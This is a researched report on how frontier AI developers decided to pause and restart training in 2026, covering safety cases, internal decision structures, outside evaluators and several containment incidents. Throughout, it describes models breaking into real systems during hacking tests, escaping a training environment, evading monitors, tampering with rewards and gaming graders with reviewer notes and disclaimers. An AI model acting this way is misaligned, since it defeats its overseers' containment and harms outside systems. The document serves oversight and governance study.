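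The safety case uses evaluation results as evidence, but it also has to explain why they support the claim. For example, a hacking score from the day-36 checkpoint is weak evidence of whether the environment will contain the model on day 60. The safety case therefore also needs a forecast of how much the model will improve, or a commitment to test it again before then. The last column matters because it lets staff know in advance which discoveries should stop the run.

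The structure also makes it easier to see when several claims depend on the same assumption. If the environment fails to hold the model once in 100 attempts and monitoring misses one escape in ten, the chance of an undetected escape is one in 1,000 per attempt only if the two failures are independent. A model skilled enough to break out may also be able to disable the monitor, which could raise the chance to nearly one in 100.

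### OpenAI's guidelines, part by part

In its September guidelines for frontier RL runs, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted structured documentation short of that standard in the meantime. Bu (卜) describes the three-part guidelines in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The documentation of technical safeguards should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. To prevent training from teaching bad behaviour, people and automated tools review the data, staff adjust the graders, and AI agents search for reinforcement learning tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Researchers also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. For containment, staff secure the training environment and the infrastructure that hosts it, and continually attack both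 to find weaknesses. OpenAI must keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and its monitoring must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour.

The unalterable records may be one of the more useful requirements, because an agent that broke out of its environment might be able to edit an ordinary log. Investigators would then have trouble finding out what it had done or when it started.

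Under the operational guidelines, someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents the findings in a "dissent report". The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a prepared plan for pausing every run that relied on the case.

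Under this last rule, approval remains valid only while the evidence for it holds. A developer that approves a run only once, before it starts, has no obvious reason to reconsider when somebody finds a flaw during training. The rule also applies to several runs at once, since many may share the same training environment.

**Investigations.** After a serious case of misalignment, researchers run experiments to find its root cause. In an ablation, they repeat part of the training without one component, such as a suspect set of tasks, to see whether the behaviour disappears. In resampling, they return the model to an earlier point in the record and let it continue many times, to see how often it makes the same choice and what affects that choice. During the investigation, staff receive regular updates and can apply to see the original records. Afterwards, OpenAI publishes its findings and the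 changes it has made. It notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), also mentions a requirement that the developer should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. If the model graded another model's answers while it was misaligned, it may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, and deleting it would not repair the model it graded.

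OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them over the following weeks. The recommendations go much further than a list of test scores, but most of the evidence still comes from the company that wants to train the model, and Bu's account gives no upper limit on acceptable risk.

### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Safety cases come from industries with decades of experience of their own failures. Aircraft engineers know roughly how often a given part breaks, and regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In nuclear power, a regulator outside the company can refuse to let a reactor start or restart, whereas the executives who can veto a training run under OpenAI's guidelines all work for OpenAI.

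The system covered by the safety case is also less stable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which draws on safety practice in industries such as aerospace, likewise ties the argument to a given system in a given context. An airliner's design stays largely fixed after approval, and its maker has to justify changes, whereas training is meant to change a model and does so at every step. OpenAI similarly expects AI safety cases to be less rigorous because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could predict from the last one.

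To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, a developer needs about three million attempts without one. A large RL run could easily produce that many sessions, but they would all come from weaker checkpoints and familiar tasks, and some might come from a model that had recognised the test. Three million sessions without a failure are good evidence about the next session of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about a stronger model in a new situation.

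In its 2024 version, *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommended that governments support independent reviewers and consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation. With independent review, the developer would no longer be the only judge of its own argument, though the failure data would still be missing.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks companies also need to change their culture. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and need the rigour of a nuclear plant. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he also criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice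 of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge.

OpenAI had drawn the opposite lesson from an episode in July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, and the company concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

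Developers cannot write tests for failures that nobody has imagined, so some learning from use is unavoidable. This is safe only while the failures are small enough to recover from, and a stronger model can make the first failure of a new kind much worse. That is a reason to look for new failures in small training runs under tight containment before starting a large one.

### What could justify a restart

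In the July episode, OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. The pause affected internal use, but the same order is sensible for a developer to follow after stopping a training run.

If a model breaks out of containment during training, the developer should start by finding the cause. For example, the grader might have rewarded any successful exploit, whatever the target. Researchers can test that explanation with an ablation, in which they remove the suspect tasks. If the behaviour persists, they have found the wrong cause, and a fix based on it probably won't work. If nobody can find the cause, the developer could still resume with stronger containment, but it would be relying on that containment to hold a model with the same tendency.

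The cause also determines where the run should resume. If an environment had a security flaw and the model's behaviour was otherwise normal, staff can repair the flaw and continue from the latest checkpoint. If the model learned the behaviour during training, they should go back to a checkpoint from before it appeared, or show that further training has removed it. They also need to remove any data the misaligned model produced for other runs.

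Developers need to test a fix enough to show that it works. Suppose the failure happened in one session out of 10,000. Even without a fix, 1,000 new sessions would have about a 90% chance of containing no failures. The developer would need about 30,000 clean sessions to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Resampling, which means rerunning the model from the moment just before the mistake, can require far fewer attempts. If the old model repeats its mistake in one-fifth of reruns, 14 clean reruns of the repaired model give about the same confidence. These show only that the repair works in that situation, so researchers should also test new situations that could lead the model to make the same kind of mistake.

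Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from producing output in any run that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. According to OpenAI, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls in August before restarting its large frontier RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

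A small run tests whether all the parts work together, including the alerts, the people on call and the repaired tasks. The developer should write down which result would stop the restart before the small run begins. Otherwise, staff who find a new problem during it can call the problem minor and carry on. The large run can then resume in stages, with a test before each increase in size, because the small model may not be capable enough to find the remaining weaknesses.

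These requirements need some adjustment if the developer stopped because of a high capability score, since there may be no fault to find. The developer has to show that its safeguards are strong enough for both the current model and the stronger one it will have by the next test. If a hacking score stopped the run at four times the last model's effective compute and the next results will arrive at eight times, testing the safeguards against the current checkpoint isn't enough. Staff could give the checkpoint extra help, such as human specialists or details of the environment's design, to imitate a more capable attacker.

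The developer also needs evidence from people who don't benefit from resuming training. A training team may have spent months on a run and have a release date to meet, so it has reasons to accept a weak explanation or a short test. A dissent report from another employee helps, but that person may share the team's assumptions and worry about delaying the company's most important project. An outside evaluator has fewer reasons to accept weak evidence, but it needs to see the original records and run its own tests before the restart.

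OpenAI's announcement of the August restart names no outside reviewer of the decision. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. A month later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep that promise in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI had just dismissed all three, including Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. They feared it might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors much more limited access. An evaluator with limited access might be able to test the repaired model but not see the records of the original run, which are needed to check the company's explanation of what went wrong.

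## Who makes the decision inside a company

The people who test a model usually can't stop its training. They write up the result, colleagues review it, and an executive decides what to do. Company policies describe this process in some detail for a model close to release, but much more vaguely for one still in training.

The table is based on the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out its policy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior employees.

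| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff, who compile the test results | Company testers |
| Reviews it | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| Recommends | No separate step | Safety Advisory Group | No separate step |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal council |
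| Can overrule | Board and Trust, if the case leans on marginal risk | Board | Not stated |
| What the board sees | The decision, the report and staff comments, after the executives decide | Whatever its safety committee asks for | Not stated |

### Where the policies are silent on training

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", and so could refuse to let a training run continue if a checkpoint did far better than expected at guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. But the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant or how soon testers must report a surprising score. The next Risk Report wouldn't require a decision either, since these reports usually leave out models in training.

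The Trust receives regular briefings that cover training, and since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The policy gives it no power to stop a training run. Anthropic's board could presumably overrule the chief executive, as most boards can, but its approval is required only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk (what Anthropic's models add to the existing danger). The policy doesn't specify who judges whether a decision meets that condition.

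At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and proposes safeguards, and the chief executive can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive responsible for deciding whether to deploy a model. It also requires a halt to development at the Critical level but doesn't specify who orders it, though this presumably falls under the chief executive's general authority.

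The same gap appears in the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. They let the committee of directors halt a model's release even if the company's thresholds would allow it, but they don't mention training. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, any one of the senior leaders who review a run can veto it. This is the clearest power to stop training at any of the three companies, though OpenAI was still revising the guidelines.

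At Google DeepMind, a council approves the plan for responding when a model reaches an alert threshold. A model can reach a threshold well before release, so the review could cover a model still in training. The company's framework named three councils as examples but didn't assign the job to any, and it didn't require training to stop while staff wrote the plan. The councils consisted of insiders. In 2025, a co-founder of the company led one, and its chief operating officer co-chaired another.

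### Conflicts built into the structure

Testers report to executives who want the model. This can affect a result without anyone being dishonest, because testing involves many small choices. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A tester whose manager is waiting to continue an expensive run has a reason to prefer the lower figure, and can probably find a defensible argument for it.

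Schedules add to the pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Even a schedule set for safety reasons can rush testers, as Anthropic's old three-month testing rule did.

The companies can also rewrite the thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two people decide how a Risk Report affects the company's plans. In July, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold for AI research. That same year, it told investors that it might imminently meet that threshold.

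This arrangement has some merit, since the people who know the models best are likely to notice a bad definition first, and Anthropic publishes each change with an explanation. But the explanation is weak protection because it comes from the company that benefits from the change. A stronger rule would delay any loosening of a threshold until after the next model's assessment, so that nobody could loosen it for a model already in training.

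### A risk officer, written reasons and protected reporting

US rules require a large bank's chief risk officer to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. An AI company could give its head of evaluations the same two reporting lines. The chief executive could still decide to go ahead with training, but couldn't keep an alarming result from the directors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees resources for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of violations. Naming an officer makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't make that person independent. When Jared Kaplan took the job in October 2024, he was also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he was among the people with the most reason to want the training runs he could refuse.

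Requiring companies to record their reasons would especially help with training decisions. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must review the models it put into internal use between reports, explain how it made those decisions, and discuss whether they still look reasonable. Its policy has no similar requirement for decisions to start or continue a training run. A page or two would be enough to record the forecast, the latest results, any disagreement among staff, and the result that would lead the company to stop the run.

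Who signs the assessment also matters. Anthropic tried a more open format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Four people signed the report. Two other employees reviewed it separately, METR reviewed it from outside, and Anthropic published both reviews alongside it.

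Staff also need a way to report problems without going through the executives. Under Anthropic's policy, they can report possible violations anonymously and choose a recipient who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not Anthropic finds them justified, and the company promises to protect staff who make reports from retaliation. Its agreements with staff can't bar them from raising safety concerns in public.

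These are good protections, but they cover only violations of the policy. The policy seldom requires Anthropic to delay a training run, so an employee might believe a run was reckless and have no violation to report. A channel for training decisions would have to accept complaints that a decision was dangerous, even if it broke no rule.

Outside review is the remaining safeguard, but the policy requires it only if a Risk Report covers a model above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusion. Williams and Freund criticised these conditions as narrow when they analysed an earlier version of the policy, before the Trust gained its power to demand a review. Timing is also a problem because reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment. Their comments could arrive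 37 days after the directors first saw the report, which is about two-fifths of a 90-day training run.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic has sought more review than its policy requires. METR examined the company's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

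The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered misalignment at length. It argues, in part, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment existed. If all three claims held, a disaster would require several unlikely failures at once.

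METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put much less weight on the alignment training and the safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

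The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This distinction matters more for training than for the models Anthropic already had. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm unnoticed, training a more capable one removes the reason for thinking it safe. Good alignment or reliable monitoring, by contrast, might carry over at least partly to a successor. The assessment also goes out of date quickly. It covered models as of mid-July, and METR published its review on 20 October. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 in between.

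Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Reviewers who rely on a company's own report can't easily find what the company missed. Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors.

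Anthropic announced its first team of independent evaluators on 15 October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. The evaluators need expertise in how tests can mislead, and they shouldn't own shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

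Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

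The first results under the new terms came out on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, along with a review of the part of the Risk Report on that subject.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
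| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR learned much more in November but could show readers less of what it had learned, so outsiders got a better-informed assessment but had to take more of it on trust. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

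Preparing for outside review can also expose errors before the reviewers read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in August, staff gathering records that METR had requested came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

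Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

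Anthropic's policy bars the people who formally review its Risk Reports from being related to, in a relationship with, or living with anyone at the company. It allows friendships, which would be hard to forbid in a small field. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in February and found serious weaknesses in the August one, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to the company.

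Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors, and they are backed by a regulator's legal powers. METR can tell the public that a training run looks dangerous, but it can't stop the run, and it needs the company's consent for access unless a law requires the company to grant it.

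Evaluators may also not know how to check what companies show them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing", because companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries about standards that rest on judgments nobody else can inspect. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

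More access is still worth having, because nobody can develop those methods without seeing how the companies work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside their developers' control. OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

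### The dismissals at OpenAI

That investigation became part of a dispute over three members of OpenAI's safety staff. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

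OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't specify the violations. In a public statement on 9 October, the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

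The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak described being told, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang was accused of opening an executive's email, but says OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that none of them leaked concerns about monitoring Astra to the news site The Information.

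Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the researchers addressed a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI gave Korbak and Wang quite different reasons, which could mean it found separate violations or was looking for a pretext. A company can have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule as easily as anyone else.

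Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the way it handled the dismissals could weaken outside review. Evaluators depend on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. If those employees don't know which conversations might get them fired, it is safest for them to share as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this problem by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and having directors review the dismissal of anyone whose job is to work with evaluators.

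### Staff concerns over unreleased models

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI worry about the companies' unreleased models. On 24 November, Mills (2026) described internal debates at the companies in an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who thought the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release their strongest internal models safely, according to the report's opening, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). Some also accuse managers of putting the race to lead in AI above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

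Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, so the report is good evidence that the disagreement exists. It is poor evidence of how many employees share the concern, because the sources are a small fraction of the workforce at two large companies and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report doesn't contradict METR's view that the risk was low in July, because the companies may have built much stronger models since then.

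The staff's fears about release apply at least as much to training, because withholding a model doesn't stop thieves from stealing its weights or the company from using it to build a more capable successor. A developer that expects it won't be able to release its next model safely has a commercial reason not to train it, because it couldn't sell access. That reason is weaker if the model is valuable for the company's own research.

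## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted, slowed or postponed training five times between July and November 2026. One decision followed a set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Three came after models had exceeded their limits, and according to Anthropic, the latest did not follow an incident.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra. On 18 August, it gave details of a pause in reinforcement learning (RL), but the RL pause had started before the slowdown. This order matters when judging how much effect the tests of Astra had.

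### OpenAI's two-week pause in RL

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July. After the emergency measures of the first days, the company stopped RL on its latest models intended for release, including part of Astra's training. It also held back its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", but OpenAI wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training". The written version is probably more accurate. OpenAI didn't mention stopping pretraining in either its August or its September post on the subject.

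OpenAI didn't publish the dates of its two-week pause, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) shows that Altman was talking about it by 30 July. If the pause was continuous, it ended by 13 August, several days before OpenAI described it in detail.

The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August, which is at least 29 days if the hold began when the pause did. It is unclear whether the run had started before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August but wrote on 1 September that it had "restarted" the run. The difference matters because delaying a run that has not started is much less disruptive than stopping one partway through.

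Before resuming training, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research environments, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring to more runs. For the largest run, it also wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but it did not specify what score or failure rate would be enough. About three weeks after the large run restarted, one of the company's research models got out of a training environment.

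### The slowdown of Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was Critical, the highest level on the company's scale. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, while work that met them continued. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including use outside reinforcement learning and evaluations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

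Many Astra jobs were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The table shows the main results OpenAI published with its confirmation.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | Ability | Astra scored 100% |
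| The same kind of test on 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | Ability | Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less, and found two unknown flaws |
| Attack on a well-defended browser | Ability | Astra got from a web page to running commands on the computer |
| Attack on a well-defended operating system | Ability | Astra got from an ordinary account to full control |
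| Requests for forbidden hacking help, written to get past refusals | Behaviour | Astra refused 91.5%, Sol 59% |
| Tasks in which an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action | Behaviour | Astra never tried to get around the reviewer |
| "Honeypot" tasks with a tempting target outside the assignment | Behaviour | Astra never attacked it, Sol did in 56% of tests |

Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test that didn't require it to. This is stronger evidence of Critical ability than its perfect score on known flaws.

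The perfect score also means that ExploitBench can't show whether Astra's successor is better at hacking. For the next training decision, OpenAI will need harder tests, such as the attacks on well-defended systems, which require specialists and take longer.

OpenAI used the behaviour results to help argue that Astra was safe to release, but they are irrelevant to whether it is Critical. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests, so if each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would get past its refusals more than a third of the time. OpenAI therefore added other defences, including filters and monitoring that can stop a session.

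OpenAI considered these safeguards sufficient for release, although it initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It had restarted the large RL run for Astra's future versions on 28 August, four days before it told the public that Astra had reached Critical. The new security requirements were in place by then, so restarting may have been reasonable. But outsiders who wanted to object had no confirmed result to cite until training had resumed.

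### Anthropic's pause in higher-risk RL

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It had looked for such cases because of OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company stopped outside partners' hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused what it called higher-risk RL environments for these models. An RL environment is the setting in which a model practises, including its task, its tools and the grader that decides the reward. Other RL continued, and Anthropic did not mention pausing pretraining.

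The RL pause lasted "several weeks". By 31 August, most of the RL had resumed, but some environments were still on hold pending human review or an updated monitor.

To restart its hacking evaluations, Anthropic had built an AI monitor that blocks an action if the model seems to be trying to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic changed the monitor for RL so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it, but didn't publish a test showing that the change worked.

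Anthropic disclosed the pause only after it was mostly over. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own RL pause was almost certainly already in force, since it had lasted several weeks by the end of the month. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) pointed out the contrast with the company's earlier position. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin that the pauses were meant to give it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

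An experiment supported looking at RL as well as the test environments. Anthropic suspected that tasks rewarding cheating had contributed to the incidents, so it trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its environment, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

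The experiment shows that cheating in training *can* produce this behaviour. It is weaker evidence that cheating caused the real incidents, because a model normally trains on a mixture of mostly sound environments. Anthropic thinks the set-up of the tests also contributed. The models had been told they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

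### Two earlier interruptions at Anthropic

Anthropic had interrupted its RL work twice that year before it knew about any of the break-ins. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and fixed the environments.

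This is close to the ideal response to a warning sign. Staff were watching the run, recognised the problem within days and lost little work. But they recognised it from a change in behaviour, which a capability test would probably have missed.

In April, Anthropic stopped changing its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating, and brought them back only after fixing them.

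The February and April measures didn't prevent the summer's problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had generally checked only a sample of the records from these evaluations, and only afterwards.

### OpenAI's halt in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. An automatic stop also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

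OpenAI's incident report linked the halt to the escape on 20 September. The cause was easy to mistake at first, because Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The report's explanation makes more sense, because stopping training keeps a model inside a faulty training environment from getting out again but does nothing about agents that are already in use.

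OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This halt seems to have been wider than the one in July and August. The company's other business continued, and it published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September and held its developer conference the next day.

OpenAI had resumed training by 23 October, so the halt lasted at most about four weeks from the announcement. The company had initially promised to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left it free to decide what would make it confident. The conditions became clearer when training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company barred internet access, moved training into offline environments, and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers.

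Those attacks revealed more ways to get out and reach the internet. Correcting only the one configuration error would have left these weaknesses in place, and the longer halt gave OpenAI time to find them. On the day it announced the restart, the company disclosed a flaw in widely used software, Reuters reported. OpenAI expects to pause again as its models improve.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

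On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Of the five decisions, only this one is known to have affected pretraining.

Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred" prompted Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). ABC News shortened this to say that the delay was not due to a specific incident or concern, which is broader than Amodei's statement. He ruled out a suspected past incident as the cause, but Anthropic might still have been worried about what the next model would be able to do. In fact, he wrote that training the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time.

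That reasoning resembles the 2023 proposal to assess a training run before it starts. But Amodei didn't mention an evaluation score or forecast behind the decision, so there is no public evidence that dangerous-capability tests played a part.

Anthropic's existing models remained available. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment and other safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In the spring, Anthropic had separately redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

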